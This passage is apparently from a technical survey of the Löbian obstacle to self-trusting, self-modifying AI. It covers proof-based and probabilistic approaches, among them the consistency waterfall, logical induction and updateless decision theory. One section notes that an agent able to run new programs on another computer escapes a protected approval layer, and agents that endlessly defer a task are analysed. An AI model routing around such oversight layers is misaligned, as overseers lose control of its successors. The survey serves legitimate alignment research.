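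In practice, a designer could start the count at a number larger than any plausible number of rewrites, and every version in the chain would be at least as strong as T₀. The restriction on each handover is then a bigger worry than the limit on length. A version can never approve a copy of itself, so even a rewrite that changed only the speed of a sorting routine would use up one of the agent's levels.

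### Two repairs that fail

The problem comes from inferring that a statement is true because it is provable, so one idea is to change the rule so that the parent no longer needs this inference. Under the new rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition refers to itself, but Gödel's method makes it legitimate. Both parent and successor then take an action only when they have a proof that it is acceptable.

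This does let the parent approve the successor, because the successor acts only if T proves its action acceptable, and any such action is acceptable by definition. But the definition also means that, for any action at all, T proves "if T proves this action acceptable, then it is acceptable". That is the premise of Löb's theorem, so T proves every action acceptable, including opening every inlet at once, and the proof doesn't depend on whether the action is safe.

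The other idea is an infinite tower of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory has axioms stating that whatever the next one up proves is true. (These are new theories, not the levels of the countdown.) No theory asserts its own soundness. A parent using one theory can hand over to a successor using the next one up, and because the tower has no top, these handovers can continue indefinitely.

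The theories in this tower are identical apart from their numbering. Anyone with a proof in T₀ can add 1 to every index in it and get a proof in T₁. For a statement that mentions no index, such as 0 = 1, the conclusion stays the same. T₀ is strong enough to prove this fact about renumbering, which gives it two premises:

- If T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1.
- If T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

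Together they imply that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then does prove 0 = 1, and so it proves every statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two constructions, the consistency waterfall and parametric polymorphism, that avoid this inconsistency, though both have drawbacks.

### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

When Yudkowsky published the draft, he said that he and Herreshoff were not claiming that this difficulty would block AI or that their formalism would suit a real AI. He compared their work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. This description is far from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't give it would be confused about what playing chess involves. The comparison is persuasive only if proof-based agents are the ideal for self-modifying AI, as the perfect player is for chess. The rules of chess define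 perfect play, but nothing comparable requires a self-modifying system to justify its changes by proof, and most critics questioned that requirement.

Fallenstein, who worked on the problem at MIRI's workshops, gave the fullest defence of studying it. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked her whether practical designs would use logic and proofs at all. She agreed that no realistic AI would find a proof that its actions lead to good outcomes, but offered two reasons to study the obstacle anyway. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Turing's proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will halt. Because similar arguments apply to simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning, she thought it unlikely that the problem would disappear once agents used probabilities.

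Later work only partly supports her. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties, so his observation removes an obstacle to trust without giving a reason for it.

Her other reason was that each rewrite must be extremely reliable. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times and should have a 99% chance of keeping its goals throughout, a risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite is low enough. The only way she knew to reach such confidence in a statement that nobody can test repeatedly was a formal proof checked by machine. Proofs about a program running on an ideal computer could then be combined with ordinary probabilistic reasoning about hardware faults.

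Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using a statistical tool called a martingale, which can keep the total risk bounded over very long periods even when every step carries some risk. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but she objected that most steps would still need extreme confidence, which no experiment could supply. An early rewrite has to work as intended even after the system becomes vastly more powerful, and nobody can simulate that more powerful system with the resources available beforehand.

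The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejected the figure of a billion. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he pointed out that ten changes, each improving a system's efficiency by 30%, would make it more than 13 times as efficient. By then it would be so much better at designing AI that the earlier work would be obsolete. He thought the relevant number of changes was in the tens at most, and that developers could bundle small edits into larger batches with little downside. With 20 changes, a 99% chance of overall success allows a risk of about one in 2,000 per change. A chain of that length would also fit easily within the countdown from T₁₀₀.

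Christiano also thought the demand for proof rested on a mistaken view of trust. An agent considering whether to build a successor has to estimate how good the world will be if the successor exists, and an agent that estimates uncertain quantities as well as people do will not get this one systematically wrong. People have no axiom that their own beliefs are true. They trust themselves because they have usually been right, much as they trust a wise colleague, and they change their minds when new evidence comes in. Christiano therefore expected researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or to be able to hand it to such an AI safely.

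His argument depends on catching bad changes by ordinary means. Earlier versions would monitor their successors, and several independent checks would be unlikely to fail together. The most dangerous errors would subtly change a system's goals while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. He thought these errors were much easier to avoid than bugs in general, but this was an intuition, and he gave no measurements to support it.

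In her reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein conceded that a system might safely make ten or twenty large improvements if it started with the right goals, reasoned as well as its human designers, and had a design clean enough for each version to monitor the next. It could then work out a more reliable method for the far longer series of changes that might follow. She was less sure that anyone could build the starting system and know that it would reason well about problems unlike any in its tests, since nobody can run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many go well. She now expected a system to save proof-like reasoning for the steps where an error would be catastrophic. For example, it might choose the algorithms for a database by informal judgement and then prove that the finished program met its specification.

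By this stage the two agreed that an agent doesn't need to prove everything it believes. They still disagreed about how much confidence testing and monitoring can give, and Löb's theorem has no bearing on that question.

Another response is to place trust outside the formal system. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that believing a logic is sound means believing something about how its symbols relate to the world, so an agent can hold this belief without encoding it as an axiom. This describes human mathematicians fairly well, but it resolves less of the problem for a machine, because the belief has to affect what the machine does. If the machine draws conclusions from the belief by fixed rules, and those rules satisfy the three facts about provability, then Löb's theorem applies to the logic and the belief combined. The proposal works only if the machine uses the belief according to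 some other kind of rule, which its designers would have to specify.

### Keeping one part fixed

Some self-modifying systems avoid the obstacle because they can't edit the part that approves changes. Milawa, a program for checking and finding mathematical proofs, is a working example. It starts with a small proof checker, A. A user can install a more powerful checker, B, by giving A a proof that B accepts only formulas that A would accept. B can then verify a further checker, C, and so on up to a full theorem prover that can search for proofs by itself.

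A comment in the discussion under *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* explains why Löb's theorem does not stop this process. The code that swaps one checker for another is a protected layer that never changes, so the proof about B doesn't have to cover how B's replacements will be approved. The proof compares what two programs accept and doesn't have to establish that what A accepts is true.

A reasoner has to go outside its own proof system to prove that system sound. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used a separate prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of code at its core follow that logic. By Gödel's theorem, Milawa's logic could not have proved its own consistency, let alone its soundness, unless it was inconsistent. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust HOL4 instead.

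Ordinary machine learning avoids the obstacle even more simply, because the system never has to prove that its later versions are trustworthy. The one-number learner with a fixed formula for adjusting its step size could diverge, but it couldn't run into Löb's theorem, and the same is true of a network that engineers train by gradient descent. A fixed meta-level removes the logical problem but doesn't prevent learning from going wrong in other ways.

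The same comment suggests that a protected layer that only people can change would probably be enough for AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks. It suggests this is less likely to be enough for AI that acts in the world, because the design assumes a firm boundary between the agent's machinery and everything the agent can affect. If the valve controller can write a new program and run it on another computer, the protected layer has no control over that program, and the controller is again a parent deciding whether to trust a successor.

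## Logical systems built to avoid the obstacle

A parent system that can't confine its successors behind a protected layer must be able to trust a successor at least as strong as itself. No consistent theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, so logicians have looked for weaker forms of trust that each version can pass on to the next indefinitely.

### The consistency waterfall

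Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's consistency waterfall repairs the infinite tower of theories, which failed because its levels differed only in their numbering. In the waterfall, each theory still trusts the next one up, but only under a guard condition that depends on the theory's number. Call the theories W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. The theory Wₙ is Peano arithmetic plus, for every kind of claim, this axiom:

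If n does not encode a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true.

Set theory here is ZFC, the standard axioms for almost all of mathematics. A program can check whether a given number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. A parent that uses W₀ checks the number 0, finds that it encodes no such proof, and can then trust a successor that uses W₁. That successor does the same check on the number 1 and can then trust one that uses W₂. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every check succeeds and the handovers can continue indefinitely.

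To see why the waterfall is consistent, suppose the check fails for the first time at some enormous number N. The guard in the theory numbered N is then false, so that theory adds nothing to plain arithmetic. The theory before it is arithmetic plus trust in plain arithmetic, which is T₁ in the finite countdown. W₀ is N levels up from plain arithmetic, so it is T_N, and every theory in the finite countdown is consistent. If W₀ contained a contradiction, set theory could therefore disprove the supposition and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can't do if it is consistent.

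Unfortunately, every theory in the waterfall also proves the supposition, I, that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory. An agent reasoning in Wₙ can argue that either n encodes such a contradiction, in which case I is true, or it doesn't, in which case whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. So if the agent can prove that Wₙ₊₁ proves I, it can conclude I. Therefore, if arithmetic proves "every theory in the waterfall proves I", then every theory in the waterfall does prove I. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that they all prove I. An agent that uses the waterfall therefore believes that set theory is inconsistent, although it will never find a number that shows this.

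The false belief does no harm to some goals. Suppose the water tank is simple enough for a program to simulate exactly. If a theory in the waterfall proves that the tank never overflows, then the tank never will. An overflow at some step could be proved in arithmetic by computing up to that step, so the theory would contradict itself, which a consistent theory can't do. The theory can still be wrong about what will happen eventually. If a pump stops only when a program finds a contradiction in set theory, the agent can prove that the pump will stop, but the pump will run for ever.

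### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use the procrastination paradox to show how mistakes in reasoning about "eventually" can make an agent useless. Their agent's only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it waits. Each later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button.

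The argument requires only that each version trust the next one's proofs. The waterfall's agents have this trust, so they can put off pressing the button forever. They don't contradict themselves, because each believes that some later agent's guard will fail. That agent would then have no reason to trust its successor and would press the button itself. Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, and it runs into almost the same paradox.

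An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory presses the button at once because it can't show that its successor's proofs are reliable. In this case, the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from putting off the press forever. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution must remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

Fallenstein had already found a sequence of theories that does this by limiting each theory's trust in the next to claims of the form "for every number m, such-and-such is true", where a program can check each case. "For every m, the tank has not overflowed by step m" has this form. Both of the troublesome arguments fail because they rely on trusting claims that lack it, namely "the button will eventually get pressed" and "some number encodes a contradiction in set theory". Every theory in the sequence proves only true statements, and an agent can keep making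 handovers indefinitely.

The restriction excludes goals that have no deadline, but it allows more than simple safety rules. Fallenstein and Soares apply the result to an agent that adds up utility over an endless future, giving later steps less weight. If the utility at each step is between 0 and 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the steps after the 20th together add less than a millionth to the total. To show that a new plan is at least as good as a fallback plan, the agent can compare finite stretches of the two. For every pair of cut-off points, it has to show that the new plan's score up to its cut-off, plus the most it could still gain, is at least the fallback's score up to its own cut-off. A program can check each comparison when the utilities are computable fractions, so the claim has the required form.

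### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe in their draft, lets every version of the agent use the same theory. Call it K. It is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol, k, for a whole number that no axiom specifies, plus this axiom for every kind of claim:

If k is greater than 0, then whatever K proves about k is true of k − 1.

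The theory is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number k stands for. If k is 0, the new axiom has no effect, so everything K proves is true. If k is 1, the axiom states that K's theorems are true when k is 0, which was just shown, so K's theorems are also true in this case. The same argument then covers every later number.

To benefit from this axiom, the valve controller has to change what it proves before acting. Each version must now show that the tank won't overflow for k steps, counting its own turn as the first. Suppose the parent acts at step 1, its child at step 2 and its grandchild at step 3. If k were 3, their proofs would cover these steps:

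| Version | Steps it must prove safe | Steps its predecessor can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Grandchild | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Child | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Parent | 1, 2 and 3 | (none needed) |

The child knows that the grandchild will act only after proving that the tank is safe for k steps from step 3. The axiom lets the child conclude that the tank is safe for k − 1 steps from step 3. The child checks its own step directly, which brings the total back to k. The parent reasons about the child in the same way. If k is 0, there are no steps to prove safe. Each version therefore proves the same kind of statement as its successor, and the number of steps covered does not shrink from one version to the next.

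K's theorems are true for every value of k, so an outside observer can conclude that the tank is safe for any number of steps. The agent can't draw this conclusion itself. It can't even prove that k is greater than 0, because K would then prove its own consistency. The paradox of the button doesn't arise, because an argument for waiting would have to work when k is 0, and in that case the agent has no basis for trusting its successor.

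The controller's trust extends only to versions of itself that act later. Suppose a copy works beside the parent at step 1 and proves that opening a valve is safe for k steps. From the copy's result, the parent can conclude only that opening the valve is safe for k − 1 steps, one fewer than its own rule requires. So the parent has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows that the copy reasons the same way.

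### Changing the logic

The mathematician Nik Weaver considered this case of an assistant that only proves theorems. Even if the parent were allowed to act on "there is a proof that opening valve 3 is safe" as well as on "opening valve 3 is safe", it might still be unable to act, because it may know only that at least one of these statements is true without having established either. This rule also wouldn't help with the Goodstein program, where the parent knows only that each number has its own proof.

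Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, handles all these cases with a new predicate, "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not it can be proved in a particular formal system. The axioms let an agent infer "A is assertible" from A. They also state that if A(n) is assertible for every number n, then so is "A(n) for every n", with similar rules for "and", "or" and "if". A final axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible.

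The resulting system proves, in a single statement, that everything it proves is assertible. Its axioms are assertible, and each inference from assertible sentences yields another assertible sentence. Weaver then changes the agent's action rule so that whenever a statement A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The controller can then run the Goodstein program, because arithmetic proves that for every starting number there is a proof that the sequence ends, which makes it assertible that the sequence ends for every starting number.

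All three facts about provability that Löb's theorem uses also hold for assertibility. But the system lacks the theorem's premise, because none of its axioms allow A to be inferred from "A is assertible". The system also does not include the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for sentences that mention assertibility.

The sentence L, "L is not assertible," shows why both omissions matter. If L held, it would be assertible, since whatever holds is assertible, but it would also not be assertible. So L is false. If the agent could infer truth from assertibility, it could then conclude from L's falsity that L is not assertible. That conclusion is L itself, so the agent would have proved a contradiction. With excluded middle, the system could similarly prove that a contradiction is assertible.

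If the underlying theory proves only truths about numbers, the extended system never proves that a false statement about numbers is assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. Weaver's example is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, but its extension proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the new rule then permits every action.

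A successor that acts for itself is a harder case, because the parent has to approve all its future judgements at once. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by restricting the successor to proving theorems. For successors that do act, he adds an infinite list of unspecified numbers, each greater than the next. An agent may act when it proves a statement of the form "it is assertible that it is assertible that ... the goal is met", in which "it is assertible that" appears as many times as the agent's number. Each agent's requirement then follows from its successor's.

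The axioms are consistent because any finite part of such a list could consist of ordinary whole numbers. However, no endless descending list of whole numbers exists. Weaver calls the approach nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution. The licensing conditions also allow each agent to activate the next without any agent ever doing the work, which is the procrastination paradox again.

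Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives up a different condition. Most of the formal logics that philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents' knowledge and belief include positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. This corresponds to the "checking from within" fact about provability. The logics also include counterparts of the other two facts, so adding self-referential sentences makes Löb's theorem derivable. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, an axiom states that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. In KD45, the usual logic of belief, the agent's beliefs are required to be consistent, but the theorem implies that it believes a contradiction.

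Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with a weaker condition. In one version, an agent believes something only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows it. The drawback is that an agent can believe something without believing that it does. This may describe people realistically, but it isn't an option for the valve controller. If a machine's beliefs are the theorems of a fixed system that includes arithmetic, it has the introspection property whether or not its designers want it.

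The change also doesn't keep the logic of knowledge consistent once it contains self-referential sentences. Take the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know the sentence, which is what the sentence states, so the sentence is a theorem. Ahrenbach's logics keep the rule that the agent knows every theorem, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a general form of this argument in 1963, and it doesn't use introspection. The paper's proof that the logics are "Löb-safe" shows that they lack one of the conditions for Löb's theorem, which isn't enough to guarantee that they stay consistent. This particular contradiction doesn't arise in the logic of belief, because that logic allows beliefs to be false.

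### Proving that a proof will exist

A more modest approach keeps the logic unchanged and changes what counts as a good successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by a user called cousin_it, provides a toy problem for testing such ideas. A program answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. It wins if it and every program in every chain of accepted successors say yes to chocolate. A program can win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies, but neither allows improvement. A program that accepts only successors it can prove to be winners runs into the Löbian obstacle and rejects itself.

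The post's first attempt is a program that accepts Y if arithmetic proves "if I am a winner, then Y is a winner". This program accepts itself, but it also accepts every loser. By the definition of winning, if the program accepts Y, it can be a winner only if Y is one. So arithmetic proves that if the implication is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the implication is then provable for every Y.

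A better program accepts a successor Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself can. Refusing chocolate counts as losing in one step, accepting a program that refuses it counts as losing in two, and so on. The program accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either. The program therefore can't lose in two steps, and the same reasoning rules out every larger number of steps.

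*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gives a simpler way for a program to accept itself as a successor. A program is defined as good if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. Payor's program accepts a successor only if it finds a proof that the successor is good. To accept itself, it must prove that it says yes to chocolate, which it does, and that every successor it accepts is provably good, which is how its code is written. It never has to infer that a statement is true because it is provable.

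Payor's definition looks like the failed rule under which an action was acceptable if it was safe or provably acceptable, but it uses "and" instead of "or". A program that refuses chocolate therefore can't be good, whatever is proved about its successors.

The program can prove that any successor will come with a proof of goodness, but it can't prove that the whole chain says yes to chocolate. An outside observer who believes that arithmetic proves only truths can infer this. Payor also calls the result brittle. The program rejects a harmless variant of itself that requires a proof that a proof of goodness exists, rather than the proof itself. In a comment, one reader worried that the self-referential definition might have several versions that wouldn't accept one another, then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes them all equivalent.

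The result for the chocolate problem depends on every program having to do its own part at once. In the button problem, a program might instead be called good if it either presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. Suppose a program never presses the button but accepts any provably good successor. If this program is provably good, it accepts itself as a successor and is therefore good. By Löb's theorem, it is then provably good, even though the button is never pressed.

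### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, turned some of this theory into working software. They used HOL4, the prover with which Myreen and Davis had verified Milawa, and built a model of HOL's logic inside HOL so that they could use the outer logic to reason about proofs in the inner copy. The inner copy's rules are proved sound in the outer logic, so any statement proved in the inner copy is true in the model. The software also proves that the statement means the same thing inside the model as outside it, so the statement can then be proved in the outer logic.

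This is the step from "provable" to "true" that the parent needed. The outer logic can take it because it also assumes that a large cardinal exists, an infinite size so great that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that anything has it. The outer logic is therefore stronger than the inner one, as T₁ is stronger than T₀. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and implemented model polymorphism, a related technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

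The implementation ran into problems that earlier theoretical work hadn't made obvious. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important came from a feature of HOL that lets a single theorem cover many types of object. Fallenstein drew the wider lesson that people who work only on the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. By then the pair had built a tool that lets a prover use its own logic's theorems under a stronger assumption, but they had not built an agent that used the tool to choose a successor. They planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

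*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) keeps the final check fixed, as Milawa does. Its system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can modify the one below. An automatic gate between each pair of levels accepts a change only if there is a proof that the change extends the language without altering what existing programs do. The proof assistant Lean checks the proof.

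In one example, the gate accepts a change that makes a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, since no valid proof for it exists. The system can also modify a gate's criteria if the gate one level up approves. Lean's core stays outside the tower, so the system never has to verify its own proof checker. Amin argues that such systems are becoming practical because language models can write both the changes and the proofs, and lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

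A real self-modifying agent built on any of these logics would need much more than a consistent form of trust. The waterfall, K and Payor's program all depend on someone having written the goal as a formula and on the parent being able to find the proofs it needs. Those conditions are easy to meet in the examples with chocolate and buttons, but Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They still expect self-improving systems to use it on their own source code whenever they need very high confidence. Demski and colleagues start instead from agents that weigh probabilities and maximise expected utility, and ask when those agents would keep their own way of making decisions.

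## Replacing proof with probability

A valve controller that acts on probabilities can hand over to a successor without proving it safe, as long as it estimates that handing over will turn out better than keeping control. It needs something closer to "if the successor assigns a 99% probability to an action being safe, then the action is about 99% likely to be safe" in place of the step from "provable" to "true".

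### Löb's theorem with degrees of belief

Löb's theorem would still apply if probabilities obeyed exact counterparts of the three facts about provability. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that the counterpart of "checking from within" has to be slightly weaker. A system that has proved A can prove that it has proved A, but a reasoner that considers A 90% likely can't in general be certain that it gives A a probability of at least 90%. It can be certain only of a slightly looser claim, such as that it gives A a probability of at least 89.9%.

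This small gap stops Löb's proof one step from the end. Let the premise be "if X is at least 90% likely, then X", and let L be the sentence "if this sentence is at least 90% likely, then X". Following Löb's steps, the reasoner can show that X holds if L is at least 90.1% likely. To finish, it would have to show the same for 90%, the threshold in L. A smaller gap lowers the figure to 90.01% or 90.001%, but never to 90%.

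The theorem's conclusion also fails when X is 0 = 1. Suppose the reasoner knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can refute 0 = 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90%. The premise "if 0 = 1 is at least 90% likely, then 0 = 1" is then true because its first half is false, but the reasoner still has no proof of 0 = 1. If the premise is instead "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", no consistent theory of this kind can prove it.

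None of this gives a parent reason to trust its successor. Under Armstrong's argument, a parent could still expect half of its successor's confident judgements to be wrong. Armstrong also assumes that some assignment of probabilities has the properties the argument uses.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that such an assignment exists. They faced a difficulty similar to one the logician Alfred Tarski described in the 1930s. A consistent language that includes arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the new result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

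The probabilistic version of the troublesome sentence is G, "the probability of G is less than 30%". A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly can't assign any probability to G. If it gives G less than 30%, it knows that G is true and should give it 100%. If it gives G 30% or more, it knows that G is false and should give it 0%.

Christiano and colleagues ask for slightly less than exact knowledge. Their reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

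if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The reasoner is therefore certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not of their exact values. If it gave G a probability of 20%, it would be certain that this probability lay between 10% and 25%, and therefore that G was true, which contradicts the 20%. A value of 40% also leads to a contradiction, because the reasoner would be certain that G was false. Exactly 30% avoids the contradiction, because every interval around 30% contains values on both sides. The reasoner is sure that its probability for G is extremely close to 30%, and gives a 30% chance that it is slightly below.

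The reasoner knows each of these margins separately. It can't combine them into the single statement that its probability for G lies within every margin around 30%, because it would then know the exact value and the contradiction would return.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to calculate them. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result, the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

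### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help in finding a computable version, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement's logical consequences as of the statement itself, and a limited reasoner can't work out all of those consequences. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as it is of the sum before calculating it.

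*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computer can meet. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the probability the reasoner gives the sentence that day, P_n. A slow proof-finding process publishes more theorems every day. The traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders, and each trader's running time on day n is limited by a polynomial in n.

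Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof came out, would gain 50 cents on every further share. A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for running such a market. It sets prices at which the traders would not trade, and includes more traders each day. Such prices exist only if each trader's orders change smoothly as prices change. For example, a trader might deal in shares of the sentence "the price of this share is below 50 cents". If it bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other, it would trade at every price. If its orders vary smoothly, they reach zero at some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells, and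 the market can settle there. For a series of sentences of the form "on day n, this sentence has a probability below 80%", the inductor's probabilities converge on 80%, much as the reasoner of Christiano and colleagues gives G a probability of exactly 30%.

A logical inductor can also learn to predict facts long before it could prove them. Suppose the valve controller's successor takes one action a day, and each action is provably safe, but the proof for day n takes far longer than n days to find. Writing down the sentence "the successor's action on day n is safe" is quick even if working out the action is slow. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to that day's sentence then approaches 1 as n grows. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy each time, wait for the proof and gain at least 5 cents. This is the kind of reasoning the Vingean principle calls for,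 because the parent becomes confident in actions it can't foresee.

The inductor handles the consistency of arithmetic similarly. It learns to expect that no search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will succeed within any computable number of steps, but its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general never converges to 0 or 1. It can therefore rely on arithmetic in every case it will meet without being certain of the general statement, which, by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent.

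### What an inductor expects of its later self

A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. If it gives equal chances to ending up at 90% or 30%, its current probability is about 60%. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a similar requirement, that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. The requirement is meant for estimators that reason deductively from arguments, rather than favouring whichever algorithms have done well so far, as logical inductors do.

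The self-trust property is stronger. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later consider a sentence φ more than p likely, it would now consider φ at least p likely:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

A claim that the inductor currently thinks 20% likely would rise to about 95% or more on the news that it would later give the claim over 95%. The exact theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ_n, one for each day, and a later day f(n):

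E_n(1(φ_n) × I_n) ≳ p_n × E_n(I_n)

Here E_n is the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. I_n is a soft test of whether the later probability exceeds p_n. It is 0 if the later probability does not exceed p_n, 1 if it exceeds p_n by a clear margin, and between 0 and 1 if it exceeds p_n by less than that. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

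The test has to be soft because a sharp one would make the theorem false for sentences such as "I will later give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor learns that the later probability was 50% or more, it should conclude that the sentence was false, however high that probability was.

Self-trust achieves with degrees of belief what the parent couldn't achieve with proofs, but it doesn't cover self-modification in general. The later self in the theorem is the same inductor running the same algorithm after more days of computation, so the theorem doesn't apply to a successor whose update rule the agent has edited.

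The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every probability to 0 on day 23 and the market would still count as a logical inductor, because the definition allows errors on finitely many days. If the controller hands over the valves on day 23, the theorem doesn't protect it from such an error. They call their algorithm theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and has poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. It also makes no decisions, even about which questions to work on.

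### Choosing as if in advance

Demski and colleagues study trust through decisions, asking whether an agent that already has probabilities would want to change the rule by which it acts. They say an agent at one moment trusts itself at another moment if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to change the choice it makes then.

Most familiar rules for maximising expected utility fail this test. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor of the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. After heads, paying only loses the agent money, so an agent that updates on its observations will refuse. Before the toss, however, the same agent would value a policy of paying at $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10),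 so it would rewrite itself to pay if it could.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason for the rewrite. The agent evaluates its options with the probabilities it started with, even after it has seen the coin, and takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Dai produced two versions. Write o for an observation, a for an action, u for utility and π for a policy, which fixes an action for every possible observation:

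- UDT 1.0: on seeing o, take the action a that maximises E(u | "I do a on seeing o").
- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π that maximises E(u | "my policy is π").

UDT 1.0 settles each choice separately, with some uncertainty about its other choices. UDT 1.1 settles all of them together.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a red and a green button. The agent presses one, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mismatch.

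Let q be the probability that a UDT 1.0 agent assigns to its other self pressing red. Pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars. Red is better when 5q > 10(1 − q), or when q is above two thirds.

| Probability that the other self presses red | Value of red | Value of green | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $5.00 | Green |
| 66.7% | $3.33 | $3.33 | Either |
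| 80% | $4.00 | $2.00 | Red |

An agent that starts out 80% sure it will press red does so on both tries, confirming its prediction, and collects $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green twice. UDT 1.0 would do the same if the two tries looked identical, because a single choice would then cover both.

If the UDT 1.0 agent could, on its first try, press green and also fix its second choice as green, it would value that option at $10, against $4 for pressing red, so it would modify itself. A theorem that the agent will not modify itself must exclude this kind of situation.

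### Three theorems about leaving oneself alone

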